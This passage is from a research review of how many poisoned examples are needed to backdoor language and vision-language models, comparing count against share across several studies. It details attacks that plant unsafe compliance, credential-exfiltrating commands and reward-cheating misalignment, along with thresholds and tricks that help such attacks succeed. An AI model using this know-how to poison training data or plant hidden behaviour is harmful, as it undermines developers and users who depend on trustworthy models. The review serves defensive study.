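For a success rate of 80%, $\ln(0.86/0.80)$ is 0.0723. The formula then gives 30.2 poisoned examples at $n = 1{,}000$, where $\ln n$ is 6.91, and 33.6 at $n = 100{,}000$, where $\ln n$ is 11.51. The attacker therefore needs about three more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger, while the share they make up falls from 3% to 0.034%.

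The difference of 3.4 examples is the same for any target success rate, because the dataset's size enters the formula only through the logarithm of a logarithm. This doesn't mean that clean data never matters. These are the formula's predictions for a fixed number of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Success at n = 1,000 | Success at n = 10,000 | Success at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
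| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Diluting the poisoned examples with clean data has almost no effect when there are 50 of them, but it cuts the attacker's success by nearly two thirds when there are ten. Adding clean data would therefore give a developer some protection against a very small attack, but an attacker could make up for it with three or four more poisoned examples.

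### How far to trust the formula

Souly and colleagues found the equation with symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of mathematical operations to find a simple one that fits. The equation's average error was below one percentage point. But they warn that many equations could fit equally well over the range they tested. Including a few more results or allowing other operations might produce a different equation. They call the result a scaling trend rather than a law.

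The equation also cannot predict a success rate above 86%, but at least one model exceeded that, reaching 96% with 100 poisoned examples. The small effect of $n$ in the equation is not strong evidence that dilution has any effect, because the researchers' selection rule favoured equations that included dataset size.

They ran similar experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's tuning service, and these show how badly a printed formula can mislead. For a backdoor that switched the model's answers into German, datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples all passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The equation fitted to these results is

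$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

This gives only 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest. Rounding may explain the mismatch. If 0.9 was rounded from 0.94, the estimates would be 54 and 63, which agree with the experiment. Rounding matters less for the Llama formula because its 0.86 has two digits, so the estimate of 30 could move by only about one example.

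The pretraining equation for Pythia doesn't include the size of the dataset. Its $\beta$ appears to count batches of 1,024 poisoned examples, so reading it as a count of individual examples would make four poisoned examples look sufficient.

When the researchers tested unsafe compliance on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they again found that the amount of clean data mattered little. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and they couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

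### Learning rate and order

The developer's settings can change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs much more than the amount of clean data does. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for a GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor that made the model switch languages. The backdoor reached 80% success with 20 poisoned examples out of 1,000 at the highest learning rate, but needed 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

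The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only while the training recipe stays the same. An attack that needs 30 under one recipe could easily need 100 under another, and the attacker usually can't know which recipe the developer will use.

The order of the data matters too. In the main Llama experiment, the poisoned examples were scattered at random, which turned out to be the best arrangement for the attacker. Putting them all at the end worked about as well with 100 or more examples but failed with 20. Putting them all at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed wore the backdoor away. (The paper isn't entirely consistent here, since it also reports that 20 examples were enough at the beginning.)

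The tests with poison at the end are an exception to the main finding. The attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 ordinary ones than after 1,000, so the earlier clean data made the model harder to poison. The Pythia copies showed no such effect, though they had been trained on very different amounts of clean text. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suggest that ordinary tuning may move the model's weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

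These results came from training with a constant learning rate. When the rate instead fell steadily to a very low value, as it does in many recipes, poison placed at the end of training had no effect because the last updates were too small. Poison scattered at random worked about as well as before. Developers normally shuffle their training data, which scatters the poison without any extra effort from the attacker.

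### Only the unrelated data varied

A more serious limit is that the clean data in the unsafe-compliance experiments always contained exactly as many refusals of harmful questions as there were poisoned examples. A dataset of 100,000 with 30 poisoned examples therefore contained 30 refusals and about 99,940 ordinary requests unrelated to safety.

In both the small and large datasets, 50% of the harmful questions were poisoned. The experiment shows that unrelated examples do little to dilute a backdoor, which matters because most training data is unrelated to any particular attack. But it doesn't show whether 30 poisoned examples would still work if the dataset also contained 3,000 refusals.

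Thousands of refusals in the training data might strengthen the model's general habit of refusing, so that overcoming it takes more poisoned examples. Or the model might learn the trigger as an exception just as quickly, since none of the refusals would contain it. *SilentCall* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. Its clean examples contained the same requests as its poisoned ones, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the data, although the attack took about 1,000 of them.

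As with *BackdoorVLM*, an attacker who has to supply the matched refusals must plant twice the stated number of examples, or 60 instead of 30. A developer's own safety data might provide the refusals instead, but then the attacker wouldn't control how many there were.

### A replication with one-word answers

A month after the original study, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) reported a similar pattern in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Each of their poisoned examples paired a harmful question and a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, including 5 to 250 poisoned ones. They trained three models for each combination and tested each one on 100 harmful questions that the original model had refused.

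With about 50 poisoned examples, both models began nearly every answer to a triggered question with "Sure". They often went on to give a harmful answer, although nothing in the training data had taught them to. For the smaller model, attack success levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same across model and dataset sizes, so 50 worked whether they made up 5% of the data or 0.5%.

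This supports the original finding, but only over a tenfold range of clean data. Tan and colleagues also matched every poisoned example with a refusal, so their experiment has the same gap. Their threshold of 50 doesn't contradict the formula's 30, because the poisons are so different.

A repeat of the test had no harmful questions in the training data and instead attached the trigger and the word "Sure" to harmless ones. It took about 150 poisoned examples for the one-word answer to become reliable. The smaller Llama model complied with only about 20% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 5% without the trigger. Attackers seem to need fewer poisoned examples when those examples are closer to the behaviour they want.

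GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the one-word answer just as easily, at about 50 poisoned examples, but it stopped after "Sure" and gave almost no harmful answers. A number of poisoned examples that reliably teaches one behaviour may therefore fail to teach the one the attacker wants. Adding clean data also reduced this model's unsafe answers to harmful requests without the trigger, from about 15% at 1,000 training examples to nearly zero at 2,500, which made the backdoor harder to notice but did not weaken it.

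### Why would the number matter more than the share?

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, using a single artificial neuron simple enough to analyse exactly. If $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction and $\alpha$ is the strength the trigger needs for the attack to work, the result depends on whether the neuron can learn a new feature from the data:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \text{ without feature learning}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \text{ with it}$$

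When the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in the first case but only about three times stronger in the second. The neuron that can learn features in effect builds a detector for the trigger, which responds very strongly once the trigger is clear enough.

The theory helps explain why dilution has a weak effect, but it doesn't derive a constant count, because both formulas still depend on the fraction. The analysis also leaves training on a finite dataset for future work, so it doesn't directly establish how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

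The number of poisoned examples needed may also be constant only for backdoors. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack without a trigger depended on the fraction of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number.

Even with a trigger, the same number of poisoned examples can give very different results. In three experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only which examples carried the poison, keeping the clean data, trigger, planted behaviour and poison count fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Researchers usually pick these examples at random, as Souly and colleagues did, so an attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer than the published thresholds suggest.

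## When does the fraction matter after all?

Three language-model studies from 2026 give the count rule mixed support. *SilentCall* confirmed it for a backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack without a trigger depended on the fraction of the data that was poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data made a backdoor stronger.

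### A thousand poisoned examples

In *SilentCall*, the backdoored model does what the user asked, but when the trigger is present it also issues an extra command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers made a clean and a poisoned version of 3,181 training conversations. The two versions of each differed only in the trigger and the extra command with its result. In 161 runs, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model issued the extra command in at least 90% of triggered tests.

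In *SilentCall*, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples. That is far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining, or the roughly 30 examples that their Llama formula gives. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 19 poisoned examples in a set of about 550 were enough for 50% success. One likely reason is that the model in *SilentCall* had to pick out one small cue in a long conversation that otherwise matched its clean version.

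The researchers also grouped the runs by poisoned share:

| Poisoned share | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

The success rate climbs from zero to 100% as the share rises, except in the 35–45% group, which did worse than the one below it. They see no steady trend because of that dip, but it could easily be chance. Small counts failed at every share, which is better evidence for the count rule.

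Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about low shares of poison. Since there were never more than 3,181 clean examples, every run with under 15% poison also had fewer than 600 poisoned examples. Nobody tested whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 clean ones. Training always lasted two passes over the data, so smaller datasets got fewer training steps. A run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples got about 97 steps, compared with about 400 for the full set. Short training may explain some of the failures at high shares.

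Using 1,000 poisoned examples does not work reliably either. Even with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

### Clean data can hide a backdoor

In *SilentCall*, how often backdoored models issued the command without the trigger depended on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor installed issued the command in at most 2% of untriggered tests. Only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit when poisoned examples were the majority.

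| Clean examples | Models with the backdoor | Of these, quiet without the trigger | Median rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The researchers put the dividing line at equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. But the number of clean examples separates the models better: 34 of 35 stayed quiet with at least 1,988 clean examples, compared with 4 of 28 with fewer. That cut-off comes from looking at the results afterwards, so it is only suggestive. Training on 6,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples would help show whether the ratio or the number of clean examples matters.

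### A change of sentiment that follows the share

Draganov and colleagues studied a much vaguer kind of harm. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Catholicism, while it gave concise answers to everyday requests from the public Alpaca dataset. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a second model classified as favourable to it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still began to name the target as their favourite.

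In the dose experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples with different mixtures of poisoned and clean answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets are 40% poisoned, so the researchers conclude that the effect depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

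This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only a twofold range and the success rate comes from 50 questions. The two sets would also do equally well if success depended on the number of poisoned examples but had levelled off before 2,000. The conclusion therefore depends on success falling when clean data lowers the poisoned share, which is how Draganov and colleagues interpret their other mixtures. That interpretation fits an earlier finding by Schrodi and others in 2025, reported by Clarke and colleagues, that a similar untriggered attack almost stopped working when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

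The choice of requests had a large effect too. Five thousand poisoned answers to very open-ended requests made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than 50% of the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests made it do so less than 20% of the time. Both sets were entirely poisoned, so neither the count nor the share of poisoned answers can explain the difference.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

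Clarke and colleagues used the same kind of hidden signal, but with a trigger. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers, in requests that all contained one particular first name. The lists contained no German. The clean data were lists the same model wrote without the German instruction, for requests with other names or no name.

Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%, it gave German answers to 72.0% of ordinary questions containing the name and to none of the others.

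The longer training that comes with more data doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones never gave more than 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and 0% with only poison. A second set of runs with 30% poison gave only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

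The explanation Clarke and colleagues offer is that the poisoned data can't show the model whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing lists, because the two always appear together. Clean lists show that it doesn't go with the task. They express this in a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

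$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty acts like $a$ extra clean examples of the task alone and $c$ extra clean examples of the trigger alone.

With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. As $n_c$ grows, the last term disappears and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$. So the formula predicts that only the poison count matters when there is plenty of matching clean data, and that almost no backdoor forms when there is none.

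The second prediction doesn't always hold. Gemma-3-4B learned the German backdoor without any clean data when given enough poison. Its best rate during training averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and 100% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

### A minimum count, with exceptions

Clean data couldn't make up for too little poison. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B gave these results:

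| Poisoned lists | Poisoned share | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 0.50% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.65% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The poisoned share alone can't predict whether this backdoor works. Clarke and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. That is a poisoned share of 0.37%, slightly lower than the share at which 400 poisoned lists had failed. In Gemma-3-4B, a 2.5% poisoned share gave a rate of 0% in a set of 30,000 and 92.0% in a set of 100,000, though the second figure comes from one run.

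But dilution mattered near the minimum. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama has the same pattern.

Batch size also changed the result. Five hundred poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones never worked with batches of 16, 32 or 64, but worked in some runs with batches of 128 or 256. This is hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' suggestion that spreading poison over more updates helps the attacker, since smaller batches spread it over more updates. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the attack needs about one poisoned example per batch on average, but the 1,500-list attack worked with half that.

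The reported count of poisoned examples may actually reflect exposures, the number of times the model trains on a poisoned example. Training once on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists gave 84.0% German answers. Training ten times on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, with the same number of exposures and nearly the same number of steps, gave 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs. Using a tenth as many distinct poisoned examples therefore lowered the rate by only 7.3 to 12.0 percentage points.

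### The same effect with visible poison

The effect also occurs without hidden signals. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave obsolete 19th-century names for birds, and the clean examples gave names still in use. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate of 19th-century-style answers to unrelated questions from at most 10% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4B. These rates are probably too high, because a hand check of 220 positive labels from related Gemma runs confirmed only 55.5% of them.

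The experiment most relevant to safety used answers that cheat on a scoring rule, each paired with a system prompt that asked for cheating. After training on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced all but 194 of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7%. A fifth as many poisoned examples therefore led to more misaligned answers, although these are each run's highest rates and all are fairly low.

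The clean data had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the honest answers, the rate was 9.7%, and with maths problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. For the number lists, the model gave no German answers when general instructions were the only clean data.

### Larger models learn more from the same poison

Model size, which differed across these studies, could also change the dose an attacker needs. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (0% to 2%) were poisoned. The count and share of poisoned examples rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show how models of different sizes respond to the same dose.

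Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour. When the poison was harmful answers without a trigger, the harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher. The increase was smaller, at 0.024, and not statistically significant for a backdoor that put security flaws into code.

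In Gemma-2, by contrast, the larger versions were apparently harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest version may just be unusually easy to poison. When Gemma-2 was excluded, the size trend was significant for all three kinds of poison after the full five passes.

Two later studies both found that poisoning had more effect on larger models. Hu and colleagues pretrained three models on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and measured the share of test requests on which each model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. In their most successful attack, that share rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Draganov and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma-3 on identical data about 30 public figures, and the sentiment in the data transferred to the largest model for more of those figures than to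 the smaller two.

These results make it more plausible that model size hid some effect of dilution in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. But model size can't explain the results within *SilentCall* or *Homeopathic Learning*, because those experiments varied the data for a single model.

### Does the trigger decide?

Most of these findings would fit the hypothesis that triggered behaviour depends on the number of poisoned examples, while changes that appear with or without a trigger depend on the poisoned share of the training data. Qi and colleagues' results with added refusals suggest that this is because clean examples can directly oppose poison that has no trigger, whereas a trigger lets the model learn to comply when the trigger is present and refuse when it is absent.

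| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Clean data | Effect of adding clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance in Llama | Yes | Mostly unrelated, with one refusal per poisoned example | Very little, except at small doses |
| Uploading credentials | Yes | The same kind of conversation without the trigger | Little on installation; hides the backdoor |
| Answering in German | Yes | The same task without the trigger | Strengthens the backdoor, except near the minimum count |
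| Favouring Catholicism | No | The same kind of concise answers | Weakens the change |

The poison in the German experiment, like that of Draganov and colleagues, never shows the planted behaviour, yet its effect depends on the number of poisoned examples once there are enough of them. So the hidden signal can't explain why the Catholicism attack depended on the poisoned share. Clarke and colleagues also removed the names from all the examples in nine settings, and the German answers disappeared every time, even in settings where the rate had been above 90%. This shows that the backdoor needs its trigger, but it doesn't show that an untriggered version would depend on the share, because no untriggered version worked.

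*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also fits the hypothesis. Models were trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers without a trigger, and the share of incorrect answers affected how broadly they misbehaved. But unless the total number of answers changes, a larger share also means more incorrect answers.

Other results don't fit this pattern well. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which a triggered attack on preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In the experiments by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful after training on data in which no more than 2% of the examples were harmful answers without a trigger. At the same poisoning rates, most GPT models failed to learn the triggered code backdoor. The 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's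 data also seem to have had an effect without a trigger, though they made up only 0.04% of the data.

It is also hard to predict which poisons are diffuse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of harmful fish recipes (10% to 30%) and harmless recipes without fish. At every share, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. They did give misaligned answers to questions that mentioned fish or the sea, and did so more often as the harmful share rose. The clean data had in effect made the topic a trigger, though nobody had added one. The reverse happened in *SilentCall*, where models trained with too little clean data issued the command whether or not the trigger was present.

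The content of the clean data may therefore matter more than the trigger alone. In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues with harmful answers, the clean data were passages from books, which did not teach the model to refuse, so a small share of poison could have an effect. In *Phantom Transfer*, the clean answers were the same kind of text as the poisoned ones but without the sentiment, so each one directly counteracted the poison. On this view, an untriggered attack depends on the poison's share of the relevant examples, and unrelated data matter little. For a triggered attack, relevant clean examples can help the model learn the trigger.

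No experiment has properly tested when the fraction of poisoned data matters. A proper test would involve planting one harmful behaviour with and without a trigger, while separately varying the amounts of poison, unrelated data and opposing data. Draganov and colleagues came close, since they also built a triggered version of their attack, but they tested that version on only one mix of 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones.

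## Should the same rule hold for image–caption pairs?

The language-model results should carry over at least in part, because visual instruction tuning trains a language model in much the same way, on small batches that mix poisoned and clean examples. A fixed number of poisoned pairs could be enough if training uses each pair equally often regardless of dataset size and if the clean pairs do little to undo the effect of the poisoned ones, but either condition can fail.

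### Exposures under two training rules

Let $M$ be the number of poisoned examples, $N$ the total number of training examples, and $B$ the number of examples in a batch. Each batch gives one training step. Developers usually choose in advance either the number of passes through the data, $E$, or the number of steps, $S$.

With a fixed number of passes, training processes every poisoned pair $E$ times:

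$$\text{exposures} = M \times E$$

The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this formula. With a fixed number of steps, training processes $S \times B$ examples in total, and on average $M/N$ of them are poisoned:

$$\text{exposures} = \frac{M}{N} \times S \times B$$

Here the fraction determines the exposures. Both formulas are arithmetic from the definitions, not experimental findings. For 100 poisoned pairs, they give:

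| | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures in one pass | 100 | 100 |
| Exposures in 1,000 steps of 128 | 1,280 | about 13 |

In 1,000 steps, training goes through the small set almost 13 times but covers only about an eighth of the large one, so about 87 of the 100 poisoned pairs in the large set never reach the model.

If success depended only on the number of exposures, the count of poisoned samples would appear to matter in experiments that fixed the number of passes, while the fraction would appear to matter in experiments that fixed the number of steps. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the Llama models trained for exactly one pass, so the count always equaled the number of exposures. The near-constant count may therefore reflect a near-constant number of exposures.

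LLaVA's recipe also fixes the number of passes over the data, at one to three. Under that recipe, adding clean data doesn't reduce how often the model sees each poisoned pair, so it can only help by undoing what the poison taught. If a developer has a fixed computing budget and trains for a set number of steps instead, adding clean data gives some protection through dilution alone, because the model sees the poisoned pairs less often.

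### How much forgetting would it take?

A toy model gives an idea of how strongly clean batches would have to interfere before the fraction mattered. Suppose each exposure strengthens the planted behaviour by one unit, and each batch then weakens it by a small share $\rho$. If the exposures are spread evenly over training, the strength at the end is roughly

$$\text{strength} = \frac{MB}{N} \cdot \frac{1-(1-\rho)^S}{\rho}$$

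When forgetting is negligible over the whole run, the second factor is close to $S$, so the strength is close to the number of exposures. With a fixed number of passes, it therefore depends on the count of poisoned pairs. When forgetting is substantial, $(1-\rho)^S$ approaches zero and the strength approaches $(M/N) \times B/\rho$, so it depends on the fraction of pairs that are poisoned.

These are the strengths for 100 poisoned pairs after one pass in batches of 128:

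| Share forgotten per batch | 10,000 examples (78 batches) | 1,000,000 examples (7,812 batches) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 96 | 13 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.3 |

A loss of 0.1% per batch would weaken the attack's effect by 4% over the small set, which would be almost impossible to notice, and by 87% over the large set. Small experiments can therefore make the count rule look safer to extrapolate than it is.

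The Llama experiments give a rough limit on how fast a model forgets a text backdoor. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32, so 1,000 examples took about 31 batches and 100,000 took about 3,125. With 30 or more poisoned examples, the attack succeeded almost as often after 100,000 examples as after 1,000. Either the model forgot well under 0.03% per batch, or the backdoor was strong enough to weaken somewhat and still work. Their formula gives a larger drop for ten poisoned examples, which fits the second explanation better.

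Real models don't forget at a constant rate. When a model has partly forgotten a poisoned pair, its loss on similar pairs rises, so the next exposure pushes the parameters harder. That should make dilution less effective than the toy model implies, as long as there is a next exposure. A single poisoned image in a one-pass run may have few or none, so of all the doses in the literature, the one-image attack is probably the easiest to dilute. (Souly and colleagues' suggestion that poison works better when spread over more updates would also favour the attacker in a larger dataset.)

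Clean examples can also interfere with a backdoor while the model is still learning it. In models that control robots, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found that they dominate updates to shared parameters and can suppress learning from rare poisoned examples.

### Triggers that clean images share

How much clean data interferes with the backdoor should depend on what the clean images have in common with the trigger. If the trigger never appears in them, no clean example trains the model to respond to it differently, though clean training can still incidentally disturb parameters the backdoor relies on. If the trigger is something like a politician's face, every correctly captioned photograph of that politician directly counteracts the poisoned pairs, so the number of such photographs probably matters much more than the size of the whole dataset.

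Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyzed a version of this competition mathematically in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. In their model, each example is a long list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes. An attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to each in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. These poisoned examples make up a fraction $\phi$ of the training set. The theory gives the linear classifier that best fits the data, subject to a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.

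Their result for squared error simplifies when the fraction is small and there are far more examples than numbers in each example. The classifier's response to the trigger, $h$, is then approximately

$$h \approx k\,\frac{\phi\,\alpha}{\lambda + s^2 + \phi\,\alpha^2}$$

where $s^2$ is how much ordinary examples vary in the trigger's direction and $k$ depends on the two clean classes. The attack succeeds when this response, multiplied by the trigger's strength at test time, outweighs the response to the example's real class.

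If the $\phi\alpha^2$ term in the denominator is much larger than $\lambda + s^2$, the poisoned fraction $\phi$ cancels out and the response stays near $k/\alpha$ as the poison is diluted. If $\phi\alpha^2$ is much smaller, the response falls in proportion to $\phi$.

To see the size of the effect, take a trigger of strength 1 and the penalty of 0.0001 that Flynn and colleagues used in one of their calculations with real images. Diluting 100 poisoned examples from a set of 10,000 to a set of 1,000,000 lowers the fraction from 1% to 0.01%. The formula then gives these responses, as multiples of $k$:

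| Variation of clean data in the trigger's direction ($s^2$) | 1% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Diluting the poisoned examples a hundredfold with clean ones halves the response to the trigger if the clean examples don't vary at all in the trigger's direction, but removes 99% of it if they vary about as much as the trigger itself. This explains Flynn and colleagues' finding that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where ordinary data vary least.

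An attacker could try to compensate with a stronger trigger in the training data, but only up to a point. In the formula, the response peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda + s^2}{\phi}}$$

When the poisoned fraction is a hundred times smaller, the best trigger strength is ten times higher and the peak response is ten times lower. Beyond that strength, the model needs only a slight response to the trigger to classify poisoned examples correctly, so the weaker trigger used at test time fails. Flynn and colleagues saw the response rise and fall in the same way in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, when they poisoned 5% of its training data and averaged the results of 25 runs.

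The theory leaves out a lot that matters for a vision-language model. It describes the best-fitting classifier rather than training, so it ignores the number of passes over the data, the order of the data and forgetting. It assumes that the trigger is unrelated to whatever distinguishes the classes, which excludes the politician's face as a trigger. A linear classifier also can't learn new features, whereas a language model may learn to recognise one exact picture as a special case. The theory is good evidence that overlap with clean data makes dilution more effective, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how many captions an attacker needs.

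In LLaVA, the overlap that matters is in the image encoder's output, since the language model receives nothing else from the image. A patch that is obvious to a person may barely change that output when the encoder is frozen. This could explain why 200 poisoned examples were too few for the small patch in *BackdoorVLM* but more than enough for a picture blended over the whole image. *BackdoorVLM* itself attributes the difference to the blended trigger's larger area.

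*VL-Trojan* (2024) took a more direct approach, designing an image trigger to separate the features of poisoned examples from those of clean ones. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with only 23 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data. This result would be expected if overlap between those features is the obstacle. However, the trigger also included text, and when *BackdoorVLM* reproduced the attack for unsafe compliance, the text alone was enough to activate the backdoor.

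### What the published experiments varied

None of this settles which rule holds for poisoned captions, because the main experiments on models that write answers kept the training set at one size:

| Study | Poisoned examples | Poison fraction | Training set | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, role-reversal prompt | 1 to 92 | 0.011% to 1% | 9,198 in total | Not stated | 60.0% to 83.5% unsafe compliance |
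| *BackdoorVLM*, small patch | 200 and about 1,000 | About 1% and 5% | 20,000 clean | 2 | 32.3% and 99.7% unsafe compliance |
| Xu and colleagues, politicians | 5 to 200 | 0.14% to 5.4% | 3,500 clean | 1 | Over 95% success above 50 pairs |
| Gulati and Raval, no trigger | 150 to 1,500 | 10% to 100% | 1,500 in total | 1 | Misalignment score of 39 (doubtful) to 71 |
| *VL-Trojan* | 23 | 0.1% | About 23,000 in total | – | Over 80% success |

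Within each study that tried several doses, the number of poisoned pairs and their fraction of the dataset rose together, so graphs of attack success against each would have almost exactly the same shape. Testing more doses on the same dataset wouldn't change that.

Comparing studies doesn't solve the problem either, because too much else differs between them. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image-trigger attacks on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model all had a 0% success rate when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, while *VL-Trojan* exceeded 80% at the same fraction. The number of poisoned pairs doesn't predict success across studies any better, since 50 pairs were enough to make a model misname a politician but 200 weren't enough to make one respond reliably to a patch.

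Most studies also report only one measure of dose, usually the fraction of pairs that are poisoned, and leave the reader to work out the number of exposures. But in *BackdoorVLM*, extra training passes strengthened the patch backdoor with the same number of poisoned pairs, so that number alone can't fully describe the dose.

### The nearest evidence comes from CLIP

No experiment seems to have varied the number and fraction of poisoned pairs separately in a vision-language model that writes answers. The closest is an early test by Carlini and Terzis on CLIP-style models. Adding more clean pairs to the dataset barely changed the effect of 300 poisoned pairs, but 75 poisoned pairs had a weaker effect in the two largest datasets.

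All the experiments used 30 passes over the data and batches of 1,024. The model therefore saw the 75 pairs 2,250 times in total at every dataset size, while the number of training steps grew from about 1,500 for 50,000 examples to 88,000 for 3 million. The weakening can't have come from fewer exposures, so clean data must have interfered somehow. It affected the smaller dose but not the larger one, much as dilution in the language-model experiments mattered mainly near the minimum count.

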